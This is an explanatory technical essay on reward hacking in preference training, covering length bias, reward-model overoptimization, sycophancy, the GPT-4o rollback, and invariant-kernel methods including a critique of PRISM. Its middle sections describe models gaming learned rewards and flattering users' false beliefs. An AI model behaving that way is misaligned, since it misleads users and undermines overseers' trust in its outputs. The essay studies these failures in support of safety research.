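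The length-only result is harder to interpret, because a preference for long answers among the simulated judges could explain at most part of it. Sampling eight responses to each WebGPT question and keeping the longest gave answers of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained for length won 56% with only 118 tokens. Training for length evidently changed other features of the answers too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy towards more descriptive text, since repetitive padding would take it further from the starting model.

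Their experiments also roughly test the $w/\beta$ rule, under which tripling the weight of the KL penalty should cut the extra length to a third. On WebGPT it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20, but on Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The rule explains why a small bias can have a large effect, but it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in a particular training run.

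The reward models seem to be the main source of the problem. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Balancing the Stack pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 62%. Yet the policy trained on this less accurate model wrote only 148 tokens on average, and the judges preferred it to the standard policy 57% of the time. Balancing was less successful on RLCD, where the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

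These correlations describe reward models from 2023. Fein and colleagues tested newer models on different prompts and responses and found much weaker correlations within a prompt. The correlation therefore probably lengthens responses less with such models, but even a weak correlation can matter if the KL penalty is small.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Longer responses are a form of reward hacking only if they aren't better, and checking that requires a measure of quality separate from the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgements by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked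 the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed $d(a - bd)$ for best-of-N and $d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested N up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training pairs raised the gold scores.

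Random error in the proxy wouldn't produce this decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, optimisation would select partly for noise, but the gold score would keep rising by a fixed fraction of the proxy's increase. A decline requires another kind of error, such as a feature that the proxy rewards beyond the point where it helps. The experiment doesn't identify such a feature. The gold model is also a reward model trained on human preferences and could have its own shortcuts, so the curves measure disagreement between two reward models rather than a loss of quality as people would judge it.

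In this set-up, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect was like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied the exponential tilt to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ its average over the rest. The optimal policy's share of agreeing responses is

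$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

so optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ is the larger. They derived a similar exact condition for best-of-N, in which the response's rank by reward replaces the exponential. Nothing can increase if the reference policy never agrees with the false belief. A strong enough tilt can still make a rare behaviour noticeable, however: a factor of 58 takes agreement from 0.1% of responses to more than 5%.

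When the KL penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while corrections score 0 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5%. Agreement has the higher average, and optimisation increases it for any $\beta$ above about 0.74. Below that value, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the higher average, and agreement falls. A few highly rated flattering responses can have the opposite effect, so a test under mild optimisation may wrongly predict whether strong optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy.

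Shapira and colleagues traced the average gap to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correction. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a higher reward on average.

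To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and attached a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each one they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Best-of-N increased sycophancy where agreement scored higher and reduced it elsewhere, as the theory predicts. Part of the scoring gap may reflect style, because the two sets of responses came from different instructions and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the mixture of prompts and on how strongly the policy reacts to each. It rose in the one pair of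 models they compared before and after PPO.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They asked which policy is closest in KL to the fully optimised one while agreeing no more often than the reference policy does. With $\beta$ as the weight of the KL penalty (they use its inverse), the answer is

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ \beta\log(m_1/m_0)\}.$$

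The penalty divides $m_1$ by the factor that makes it equal to $m_0$, and is zero where optimisation wouldn't have increased agreement. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, where the flattering answer scored 1.2 and the correct one 0.4, the penalty is 0.8. The policy then goes back to giving each answer half the time, so the correction prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove any that was already in the reference policy.

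Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction is minimal but didn't train a policy with it. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derived a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Both versions need reliable ways to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. A policy may learn to exploit mistakes in the agreement detector, such as by endorsing a claim through selective framing. A system that could reliably identify false beliefs would need much of the knowledge that the reward model lacks.

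They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the response, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They didn't test this, but consumer products often collect feedback this way.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail about training and testing.

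OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed its system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day.

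OpenAI was in a position to know these facts about its own actions, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports a test that retrained the model without the new signal. The posts also don't give the weights, describe the primary signal or state how much sycophancy increased.

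The explanation is plausible given how the tilt works, because changing the weights on the signals can change the model's behaviour even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an agreeable response 0.3 below a frank one and user feedback scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agreeable response's combined score is 0.14 lower than the frank one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts out agreeable half the time ends up agreeable 20% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

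OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because a small group of users had liked it in a trial. The trial measured users' thumbs ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used the product. A policy that had learned to earn approval would probably do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on a reward signal built from the same kind of feedback.

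### Length growth without a separate reward model

The explanation so far assumes a fixed reward model that scores the policy's responses. DPO also produces longer responses, although it has no such model and, in its usual form, never scores the policy's own responses during training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's HH data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the HH data, while the averages for the Reddit summaries were 38 and 35. The trained models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer responses.

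Dividing the gap by $\beta$ accounts for a good part of this. At $\beta = 0.1$, this rule predicts about 39 extra tokens on the HH data and 27 on the summaries, or increases of roughly 50% and 75%. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that the training pairs' small preference for length has a large effect on output length even without a separate reward model.

Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own responses. A check on held-out preference pairs would therefore have missed the problem. However, part of the correlation on the policy's own responses comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is a sum of one term per token, and these terms are positive on average for text the policy writes, so longer responses tend to have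 higher totals even if training never favoured length.

Adding a per-token penalty to the DPO objective kept responses much closer to their original length. At matched lengths, these models won up to 20% more often on the HH data than ordinary DPO models. But controlling length doesn't remove reward hacking in general, and a policy under a length penalty can become overconfident instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found the same rise and fall in quality in DPO and two related methods that Gao and colleagues had seen. Many models with weak KL control peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. A length penalty changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the decline. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference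 pairs had no clear relation to the quality of the policy's responses.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the training objective constrains the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data, and training often makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the pairs contain no direct information about. The exponential tilt can't be used to predict which responses will gain, because it requires a score for every response in advance, and in DPO those scores change along with the policy.

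## What does it mean for a kernel to be invariant to a group of transformations?

If a reward model gave the short and long versions of every response the same score, a policy could not increase its reward by making its responses longer, however small $\beta$ was. Kernel methods can build this kind of invariance into a function before training. The theory comes largely from image recognition, where shifting a handwritten digit slightly to the left should not change its label.

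### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel $k(x,z)$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-z\|^2}$, for example, is 1 when two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A feature map $\Phi$ turns each input into a vector, possibly an infinitely long one, so that $k(x,z) = \langle\Phi(x),\Phi(z)\rangle$. For vectors with two entries, squaring the ordinary inner product gives

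$$(x_1z_1 + x_2z_2)^2 = x_1^2z_1^2 + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2 + x_2^2z_2^2,$$

which is the inner product of $(x_1^2, \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2, x_2^2)$ with the same expression in $z$. This feature map lifts points from a flat sheet onto a curved surface in three dimensions. No straight line on the sheet separates the points inside a circle from those outside it, but a flat plane through the three-dimensional space does.

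A feature map exists exactly when the kernel is positive definite, as Haasdonk and Burkhardt (2007) explain in *Invariant Kernel Functions for Pattern Analysis and Machine Learning*. A kernel is positive definite if the matrix $K$ of its values on any finite set of inputs satisfies $v^\top K v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. A typical kernel method predicts with a weighted sum over the training inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$. The prediction depends on the new input $x$ only through the kernel values $k(x, x_i)$, so it doesn't change under any transformation of $x$ that preserves those values.

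### Groups and orbits

A set of transformations is a group if it includes the transformation that does nothing, if applying any two members in turn has the same effect as applying a single member, and if every member can be undone by a member of the set. *Equi-Tuning* (2022) gives the example of rotating a square image by multiples of 90 degrees. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, in this case four pictures.

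We can picture each orbit as a ring of points in the space of all images. Every image lies on exactly one ring. If two orbits shared an image, we could use inverses to transform any member of one into the shared image and then into any member of the other, so the two orbits would be the same. A function is invariant if it is constant on each ring.

Some groups act exactly on text. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) uses SCAN, an artificial language in which the command "walk after run" has the correct output "RUN WALK". Making the same verb substitutions in the command and the output gives another correct pair. There are 16 pairs of this form, and they fall into four orbits of four. *Learning with Group Invariant Features* (Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio, 2015) uses strings of five characters from an alphabet of eight. A string's label depends only on whether two particular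 characters appear in it, so rearranging the string never changes the label. The 32,768 possible strings form 792 orbits, so an invariant method has far fewer cases to learn.

### The Haar-integration kernel

Most ordinary kernels are invariant only when both inputs undergo the same transformation. For example, rotating two points around the origin by the same angle preserves the distance between them, but rotating just one usually changes it. Haasdonk and Burkhardt call a function totally invariant if it keeps its value when each input undergoes its own transformation. Removing a length shortcut requires total invariance, because one response in a pair may be long and the other short.

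Haasdonk, Vossen and Burkhardt (2005) achieve this by averaging in *Invariance in Kernel Methods by Haar-Integration Kernels*. They start with a base kernel $k_0$, apply every transformation in the group $G$ to each input, and average over all the combinations:

$$K(x,z) = \frac{1}{|G|^2}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{g'\in G} k_0(gx,\, g'z).$$

For an infinite group, such as rotations by any angle, an integral replaces the sums. The kernel is named after the Haar measure, which is the uniform distribution over the group.

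$K$ is invariant because transforming its inputs only reorders the terms of the sum. When the inputs are transformed by any $h$ and $h'$ in $G$, the terms become $k_0(ghx, g'h'z)$. As $g$ runs through the group, $gh$ takes each value $u$ in the group exactly once, because $gh = u$ has the single solution $g = uh^{-1}$. The same holds for $g'h'$. The sum is therefore unchanged, and $K(hx, h'z) = K(x,z)$.

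Two unit vectors 60 degrees apart have a squared distance of 1, so the base kernel $e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2}$ equals $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.607. Flipping the sign of one vector makes the angle 120 degrees and the squared distance 3, which lowers the kernel to $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.223. The group with two members, "do nothing" and "flip the sign", gives four combinations of signs for the pair. Two combinations give 0.607 and two give 0.223, so the average is 0.415 whichever signs the vectors had at the start. The averaged kernel keeps some information about the angle, since it is 0.568 for identical vectors and 0.368 for perpendicular ones.

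If the base kernel is the plain inner product, the averaged kernel is 0 for every pair of vectors. The inner product of the two vectors here is 0.5, or −0.5 after one flip, so the average is 0. Haasdonk and colleagues describe $K(x,z)$ as the inner product of the average of $\Phi(gx)$ and the average of $\Phi(g'z)$, both taken over the group. For the plain inner product, the features are the vector itself, and the average of $x$ and $-x$ is zero. The squared inner product avoids this problem because its features, such as $x_1^2$, are the same for $x$ and $-x$.

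Averaging can also leave a kernel unchanged. Haasdonk and Burkhardt shifted points by up to a fixed distance in both directions along a line. The average of the shifted copies is the original point, so the averaged inner product equals the ordinary one and gains no invariance. The effect of averaging therefore depends on the base kernel as well as on the transformations.

A group can also be too large for the task. A digit tilted by a few degrees is still the same digit, but a function that is exactly invariant to small rotations must be invariant to all rotations, because small rotations add up to large ones. Such a function can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Haasdonk and colleagues therefore also average over limited ranges of transformations, which gives approximate invariance. In their test on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, the error rate was 4.5% with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, 3.9%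 with the best range of rotations and 3.2% with shifts of up to two pixels. They picked the best settings on the test images, so all three figures are somewhat optimistic.

### A random feature map

A group with 1,000 members requires a million evaluations of the base kernel for every pair of inputs. Some kernels need fewer. In the sign example, flipping both vectors gives the same value as flipping neither, so two evaluations are enough. Mroueh and colleagues constructed a feature map that approximates an invariant kernel without transforming the inputs. The inputs are unit vectors with $d$ entries, and the procedure has five steps.

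1. Draw $m$ random vectors, called templates, from a normal distribution scaled so that their typical length is about 1. Replace any that are much longer with the zero vector.
2. Draw a random sample of group members, apply each one to every template and store the results.
3. For an input $x$ and a template $t$, compute the dot product of $x$ with every stored version $g_it$.
4. Choose $2n+1$ evenly spaced thresholds from $-s$ to $s$, where $s$ is slightly more than 1, and record the share of the dot products at or below each threshold. These shares are the empirical distribution of the dot products, sorted into bins.
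5. Join the shares for all the templates into one vector, $\Phi(x)$, with $(2n+1)m$ entries, and rescale it by a constant.

The method requires unitary transformations, meaning ones that preserve inner products, such as rotations and reflections. Then $\langle hx, gt\rangle = \langle x, h^{-1}gt\rangle$, so transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the templates. If the stored versions cover the whole group, this only reorders the list of dot products, so the share below a threshold stays the same. If they cover only a random sample of the group, the invariance is approximate.

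In the sign example, suppose the dot product of $x$ with a template $t$ is 0.3. The stored versions of the template are $t$ and $-t$, so the dot products are 0.3 and −0.3. The shares of these at or below the thresholds −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1, and $-x$ gives the same five shares. If the dot product of $z$ with $t$ is 0.6, its shares are 0, ½, ½, ½ and 1. The feature map thus ignores the sign of each vector but still distinguishes $x$ from $z$.

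### The distance between orbits

The inner product of two of these feature vectors has a geometric meaning. For two dot products $a$ and $b$, the thresholds above both cover a range of length $s - \max(a,b)$. With many fine thresholds, $\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(z)\rangle$ therefore approaches the average of this quantity over templates and group members. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Over random templates the sum averages to zero, and half the gap averages to the distance between the transformed inputs divided by $\sqrt{2\pi d}$. The result is approximately $s - d_G(x,z)$, where

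$$d_G(x,z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{g,g'}\,\|gx - g'z\|}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

is the average distance between a point on one orbit and a point on the other, up to a constant factor. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{g,g'}$ stands for the average over independent, uniformly random members $g$ and $g'$ of the group.

Mroueh and colleagues proved that this approximation holds for all pairs in a set of $N$ inputs at once. For an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$ with probability $1-2\delta$, apart from small terms that vanish as $d$ grows, it is enough to have

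$$n \ge \frac{3}{\varepsilon_0}, \qquad m \ge \frac{9C_1}{\varepsilon_0^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}, \qquad |G| \ge \frac{9C_2}{\varepsilon_0^2}\log\frac{Nm}{\delta}.$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of sampled group members, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants left unspecified in the theorem. Halving the error takes twice as many thresholds and about four times as many templates and group samples. A larger data set adds little to these requirements, because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm.

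The theorem holds when the group is compact and acts unitarily, and the inputs lie on a sphere. Compactness ensures that a uniform distribution over the group exists. The result also extends to inputs of different lengths, as long as those lengths have an upper limit.

Despite its name, $d_G$ is not a true distance, because an orbit's distance from itself isn't zero. In the sign example, before division by $\sqrt{2\pi d}$, it is 1 for two identical vectors, 1.37 at 60 degrees and 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. The differences between orbits also become very small in high dimensions. With $d$ = 4,096, a typical size for the internal vectors of an 8-billion-parameter language model, $d_G$ cannot exceed 0.0125. To guarantee an error of 0.001 there, the theorem requires 3,000 thresholds on each side of zero and 9 million templates, multiplied by $C_1$ and the logarithm. This is a worst-case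 figure, and the actual error from sampling templates should be much smaller because the dot products themselves cluster around zero in high dimensions. But this clustering makes the choice of thresholds important, because with only ten on each side, almost every dot product would fall into one of the two bins next to zero.

A further theorem shows that if the training data contain just one member of each orbit, a linear model on these features does nearly as well on the other members as the best function in a large invariant class. In the string experiment, 25 templates were enough to beat both raw characters and character counts, and to come close to the exact Haar-integration kernel.

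This guarantee requires that a transformation never changes the probability of a label and that all versions of an input are equally common. Preference data can break either condition. Labellers who like length for its own sake break the first. If labellers always choose the better response and good responses tend to be longer, the first condition holds but the second fails, because long versions of good answers are more common than short ones. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) relaxes the requirement on the data to approximate equality, but a shortcut is by definition a feature whose link with the label changes between data sets. An invariant reward could still work well on such data, but this guarantee wouldn't apply.

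### Do edits to a text form a group?

Ye and colleagues restate these results for PRISM and assume that changes of length or tone belong to a compact, unitary group. They don't derive this assumption from any property of text, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

Many edits have no inverse, so they can't belong to a group. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) points out that members of a group can't remove information, which rules out cropping an image. Shortening a response can also remove information. Two different essays on Canberra can have the same one-line summary, and no rule for lengthening it could recover both essays.

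Instructions such as "make this flattering" have a related problem. If applying the edit $g$ a second time changes nothing, then $g\cdot g = g$, and applying the inverse to both sides shows that $g$ is the identity. So an edit that sets the tone to a fixed level can't belong to a group unless it never changes anything. If the second application adds more flattery, the strength of the edit depends on who or what carries it out and on the starting text.

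In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model change the sentiment of responses and then change it back. The reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if the edits had affected only sentiment. This may be partly because language models also correct errors when they rewrite. GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos, whichever way it was changing the sentiment. In one example, a reviewer called a film the worst movie and gave it a 2 instead of a 1. The rewrite called it the best movie but left the rating at 2.

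Length poses a problem even if the edits are exact. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) notes that addition on sizes and counts is only a monoid, a set of transformations that has a "do nothing" member but may lack inverses. For example, you can't undo the addition of 100 words by removing 100 words from a 40-word answer. Allowing negative lengths would supply the inverses, but the resulting group isn't compact, so it has no uniform distribution to average over. Letting lengths wrap around would make it compact, but then adding a sentence to the longest permitted answer would produce the shortest one, which no real edit does.

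For the action to be unitary, lengthening would have to rotate or reflect all the encoder's response vectors in the same way, which would preserve the distance between any two of them. This is unlikely in general. The one-line answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" have little in common, but most encoders would probably place them closer together if both were followed by the same three paragraphs of Australian history. Researchers could test this by measuring distances before and after an edit.

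Finally, the edits must leave the quality of the response unchanged. Changing the length can alter quality, since extra words can add information, and changing whether the response agrees with the user is a bigger problem. Adding or removing praise for the user's knowledge doesn't affect the facts, but changing "yes, it's Sydney" to "no, it's Canberra" corrects a wrong answer. A reward that is invariant to this edit can't reward correctness, just as a fully rotation-invariant classifier can't tell a 6 from a 9. Small edits also add up, so if adding one sentence never changes the score, a one-line answer must score the same as any 3,000-word answer that starts with it.

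For edits to length and tone to act as a group, each edit would need a fixed effect and an exact inverse, any sequence of edits would have to be equivalent to a single edit in the set, and the set would have to be compact. The encoder would also have to represent the edits as rotations or reflections, and no edit could change the quality that the reward is meant to measure.

Narrower edits can meet the conditions for a group. The reorderings of four multiple-choice options form a group of 24 permutations, and the right answer stays the same as long as no option refers to another by its position. A rule that removes a stock opening phrase if it is present and adds it if it isn't is its own inverse, but if the phrase expresses doubt, the edit changes how well the stated confidence fits the answer. Swapping two demographic wordings of a prompt also forms a group of two. *Aligning Language Models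 Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) averages a response's reward over both wordings. This affects training only when the wording changes some responses' rewards more than others, because the training algorithm subtracts the mean reward for each prompt, which cancels any gap that is the same for every response.

A kernel can still be averaged over edits that don't form a group. Haasdonk and Burkhardt's version accepts any set of transformations and remains positive definite if the base kernel is, but the proof of invariance no longer applies. Suppose a number represents a response's length, the base kernel is $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, and the only transformations are "do nothing" and "add one step". Without averaging, a response has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.61 with its lengthened version. With averaging, the values are 0.80 and 0.59. The gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.22 but doesn't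 close, because the lengthened response can be lengthened again and no transformation shortens a response.

Whether approximate invariance is good enough depends on the application. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reports that averaging over sets that aren't groups can come very close to perfect invariance. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this is harder for text than for images, since even subtle changes to a sentence can alter its meaning and style. According to *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022), most guarantees for training on transformed copies hold only for groups, and how to state them for arbitrary transformations was still an open question.

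Two experiments with paraphrases suggest that the difference matters for language. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) compared exact symmetries of graph problems with rewordings by a language model. Averaged over the rewritten versions, accuracy on counting edges was 1.00 with the exact group and 0.87 with the paraphrases. On deciding whether a graph is connected, it was 0.94 and 0.79, respectively. Some paraphrases had changed the correct answer, and others were harder for the model to solve. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that judge recorded behaviour against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases of each instruction made them more stable, but contradictory rankings remained. Edits that deliberately change length or tone are likely to be further from a group than paraphrases, which are at least meant to preserve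 content.

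## How does PRISM turn invariant kernels into a training loss?

In PRISM, Ye and colleagues measure a short list of shortcut features in every training response and add two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, without editing text or averaging over a group. One term depends on how similar the two responses in a pair are in these features. The other penalises correlation between the features and the reward model's scores across a batch, the set of examples that the network processes before each update.

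### The shortcut features

Each feature is a number, which comes either from a simple count or from GPT-4o.

| Feature | How PRISM measures it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters | No upper limit |
| Lexical diversity | Type-token ratio: different tokens divided by all tokens | 0 to 1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-4o rates how much the response agrees with or flatters the user | 0 to 10 |
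| Tone | GPT-4o rates how formal the text is | 0 to 10 |
| Creativity | GPT-4o rates creativity and originality | 0 to 10 |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4o rates how helpful and informative the response is | 0 to 10 |

For example, "The capital is the city of Canberra" has seven words, six of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.86 if each word is one token.

Some of the ratings poorly match the shortcuts they represent. Ye and colleagues describe tone as agreeableness, or as positive or negative wording, but for this rating they ask GPT-4o only about formality, and a casual reply can be very flattering. The sycophancy rating measures agreement whether or not the user is right, so a plain "yes" counts as agreement whether the user says Australia's capital is Canberra, which is correct, or Sydney.

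When a call to GPT-4o fails, a score based on word counts replaces the rating. For sycophancy, the score starts at 5, gains half a point for each word or phrase such as "absolutely", "definitely" or "I agree", and loses half a point for each "however", "actually" or "I disagree". Under this rule, "You're absolutely wrong, Sydney is definitely not the capital" scores 6, the same as "Absolutely, Sydney is definitely the capital". The paper outlines a similar method for tone but none for creativity or helpfulness, and it doesn't report how often the calls failed.

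The paper is also inconsistent about which features went into the final model. It describes length as a character count in one place and a token count in another. Its implementation details mention a sentiment feature without explaining how to measure it, and tone appears only in the rating instructions and the later analysis.

The training data combine eight public collections and contain about 796,000 pairs. The largest collection is UltraFeedback, with 340,000 pairs that GPT-4 labelled. Getting three ratings for every response would take up to 4.8 million calls to GPT-4o, or fewer if some responses appear in several pairs. Ye and colleagues store the ratings for reuse and acknowledge that this kind of feature extraction can be costly.

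### The full loss

Let $\phi_j(x,y)$ be the value of feature $j$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $J$ be the number of features. PRISM compares the chosen and rejected responses on each feature with a Gaussian kernel, also known as a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and takes a weighted average:

$$K(y_c,y_r\mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\phi_j(x,y_c)-\phi_j(x,y_r)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right), \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_j = 1.$$

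The width $\omega_j$ sets how quickly each kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as the two values move apart. The weights $\alpha_j$ come from a softmax layer, which turns $J$ trainable numbers into positive weights that add up to one.

For $N$ pairs with margins $\Delta_i$ and kernel values $K_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\sigma\big(\Delta_i - \lambda_1 K_i\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{j=1}^{J} \rho_j^2,$$

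where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and feature $j$ across the responses in a batch. The last sum is the decorrelation penalty. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both zero, only the Bradley-Terry loss remains.

Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ rise linearly from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training, then fall to 0.06 by the end. Ye and colleagues did not specifically tune these values. They present the schedule as curriculum learning, in which the training task starts easy and gets harder. Because the two coefficients always change together, we cannot tell from the schedule which term matters more.

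The kernel's behaviour depends heavily on the widths, which the paper does not report. If every width were 1 and the features kept their raw units, almost no pair would match in length, because a difference of three characters would reduce the length kernel to 0.0001. Almost every pair would match in diversity, because even a large difference of 0.2 in the type-token ratio would leave the diversity kernel at 0.96.

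The paper doesn't give the batch size or the learned $\alpha_j$ either. Its checklist refers to an anonymous code link in a footnote to the abstract, but the posted version has no such footnote, and the paper's conference page has no code link.

### A slightly larger margin for matched pairs

Because of the kernel term, pairs whose responses have similar shortcut features need a larger margin to reach the same loss. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, a fully matched pair ($K = 1$) needs a margin of 1.1 to reach the loss that an unmatched pair ($K = 0$) reaches with a margin of 1.

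The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair has a slope of size $\sigma(-\Delta)$ with respect to the margin, and the kernel term changes this to $\sigma(\lambda_1 K - \Delta)$. For a fully matched pair with a margin of 0, the slope rises from 0.500 to 0.525, or 5%. The increase is about 1% at a margin of −2, where the model strongly prefers the wrong response. It is 9% at a margin of 2 and approaches $e^{0.1} - 1$, or 10.5%, for very large margins. The largest percentage increases apply to pairs that the model already ranks correctly and that have little influence on its updates.

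These figures are for the highest value of $\lambda_1$ and a match on every feature. If six features have equal weight and the responses match on only three, $K$ is 0.5 and the increase at a margin of 0 is 2.5%. When $\lambda_1$ is at its final value of 0.06, a full match gives an increase of 3% at the same margin.

Ye and colleagues say the term subtracts the effect of the spurious features, so the model has to widen the margin through the intended ones. But the kernel measures similarity, so the term subtracts the most when the two responses have the same shortcut features, which then contribute nothing to the margin. It also subtracts the same amount whether the chosen response is 500 characters longer or 500 characters shorter than the rejected one, so it can't cancel a length bonus, which raises the margin in the first case and lowers it in the second.

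A better argument for the term is that matched pairs are good evidence about quality. If two responses have the same length and tone, those features can't explain why a labeller chose one of them. Giving such pairs more influence should strengthen the reward's dependence on other features. The change is small, though, and comes only from reweighting the pairs. The extractors are fixed, so changing the reward model can't change $K$, and the term doesn't penalise the model for using length.

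This effect can be small. In the earlier example with a rough quality check, the best score gave bonuses of 1.39 for quality and 0.41 for length. Suppose the responses have equal length in half of the pairs, and that $K$ is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the best score's quality bonus rises to 1.42, while its length bonus stays at 0.41. The length bonus is slightly smaller relative to the quality bonus, but a policy optimised against this reward would have the same incentive to write longer responses as before.

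The term also gives little extra influence to the pairs that most clearly contradict a shortcut. In the Australian example, the labeller chose a short correction over a long, flattering response that was wrong. The two responses differ greatly in length and sycophancy, so the kernels for those features are close to 0, and the pair has little more influence than it would under the ordinary loss.

### What the learned weights do

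A higher $K$ always raises the loss, so training pushes the softmax weights towards values that reduce $K$. Suppose the length kernel averages 0.3 over the training pairs and the tone kernel averages 0.9, because responses to the same prompt are usually about equally formal. With equal weights, $K$ averages 0.6. Moving all the weight to length cuts the average to 0.3 and lowers the loss without changing the reward model.

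If unchecked, this process favours whichever feature differs most between chosen and rejected responses, relative to its kernel width. That feature might be an important shortcut, since a feature can't predict the label in pairs where both responses have the same value. But a feature can also differ widely without predicting the label. The loss doesn't reward the softmax layer for finding features the reward model relies on. The process also weakens the kernel term, because fewer pairs then count as matched.

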